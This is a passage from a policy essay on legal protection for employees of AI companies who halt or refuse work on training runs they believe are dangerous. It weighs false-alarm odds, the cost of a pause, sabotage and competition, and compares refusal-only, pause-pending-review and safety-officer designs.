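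Employers' most obvious objection is that employees will halt safe work by mistake, which can happen more often than intuition suggests. Suppose fifty engineers see the same test results for a safe model, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is too dangerous to continue. If they judge independently and any one of them can stop the run, there is a 64% chance that somebody will. The decision effectively rests with the most alarmed engineer, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Requiring two engineers to agree reduces the chance to 26%, and requiring three reduces it to 8%.

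A two-person rule is more likely to miss a danger when few people see the evidence. If only three engineers see the evidence of a real danger and each has a 50% chance of recognizing it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will recognize it but only a 50% chance that at least two will. I therefore expect a two-person rule to work for results that circulate widely and to fail for those a small team keeps to itself, which may well be more dangerous.

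Workers with the power to stop a job have so far used it too little rather than too much. At the rate recorded for Swedish safety representatives, an AI company that gave the power to 2,000 staff would have about two stops a year. The true Swedish rate is higher than the recorded one, but it would have to be many times higher to disrupt a company.

The cost of a mistaken stop depends on how long it lasts. If a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 48-hour pause costs $9.6 million. That is worth spending if the pause has about a 1% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, the amount SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The figures for the pause are invented. They leave out the cost of delaying the product, but they also assume that the chips sit idle, when the company could use them for something else. An open-ended stop would be much harder to justify.

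Sabotage is a more serious worry than honest mistakes. A disgruntled employee, a rival's spy or someone with a stolen password could misuse a stop button. But training runs save copies of the model at intervals, so an orderly pause loses little work. A law could protect only employees who give their name and a written reason, and who leave the saved copies and the system intact. Stolen passwords would still be a risk, but the company already faces that risk with every engineer who can stop a run for technical reasons.

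Companies also fear losing ground to less careful rivals. Coxon's complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other than about safety suggests that neither would readily choose to give its staff the power to halt work. A statute would put the same burden on every American developer, though not on foreign ones. A delay of a few days is also short compared with OpenAI's voluntary two-week pause of parts of its training. The objection would be stronger if pauses became frequent.

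The best objection to protecting employees who halt work is that reporting would be enough if a board or regulator could act quickly. An engineer who could phone an official with the power to stop a run that night would have little reason to stop it alone. No such official exists now. According to Ganz and Koch, SB 53 doesn't require developers to do anything about a risk until harm has occurred. They also cite an AIWI survey of frontier company employees in which every respondent doubted that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. AIWI campaigns on this subject, and the people who answer its surveys may be unusually worried. The emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act would provide some of the quick action that the objection depends on, but only if employees could reach the people who issue them.

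### Three ways to design the protection

| Design | Who can halt | What happens to the run | Who decides whether it continues | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal only | Any employee, for their own task | Someone else can start it | The company | May not delay the work at all |
| Pause pending fast review | Any employee, or any two | It stops for a fixed time, such as 48 hours | A reviewer outside the training team | Needs a reviewer who is quick, expert and independent |
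| Designated safety officer | One officer or a few | It stays stopped until the officer or a reviewer releases it | The officer, with an appeal to the board or a regulator | Depends on one person's nerve and access to information |

Protecting refusals would be the easiest option to enact, because Congress or California could copy New York's wording. It would let an engineer follow their conscience without losing their job, and managers would find it hard to ignore several refusals on one team. It would not help an engineer who notices at night that something is going wrong in a run already under way.

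A law that protected pauses pending review would cover that engineer. It could protect anyone who honestly and reasonably believed there was a serious danger, used the company's procedure and gave written reasons, even if the reviewer disagreed. It would be hard to find a suitable reviewer. One chosen by the company, as in offshore drilling, wouldn't be independent, and American AI regulators don't have the staff to rule on stops as Sweden's regulator does. A board committee could review stops if it had its own experts on call, and so could the licensed outside assessors that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to hire.

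A designated officer would produce fewer false alarms and could have training, full access to test results and strong job protection. But the officer can act only on what people tell them, so ordinary staff would still need protection for reporting. The officer would also need protection from being removed for an unwelcome stop. Swedish unions appoint most safety representatives, but AI companies have few unions, so someone else would have to choose the officer. If management does, it will probably choose someone unlikely to use the power.

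A pause and a right to refuse would work better together than alone. Once the reviewer allowed the run to continue, the engineer could no longer stop it for everyone but could still decline to work on it. The company could then go ahead with people who had read the objection and were willing to do the work.
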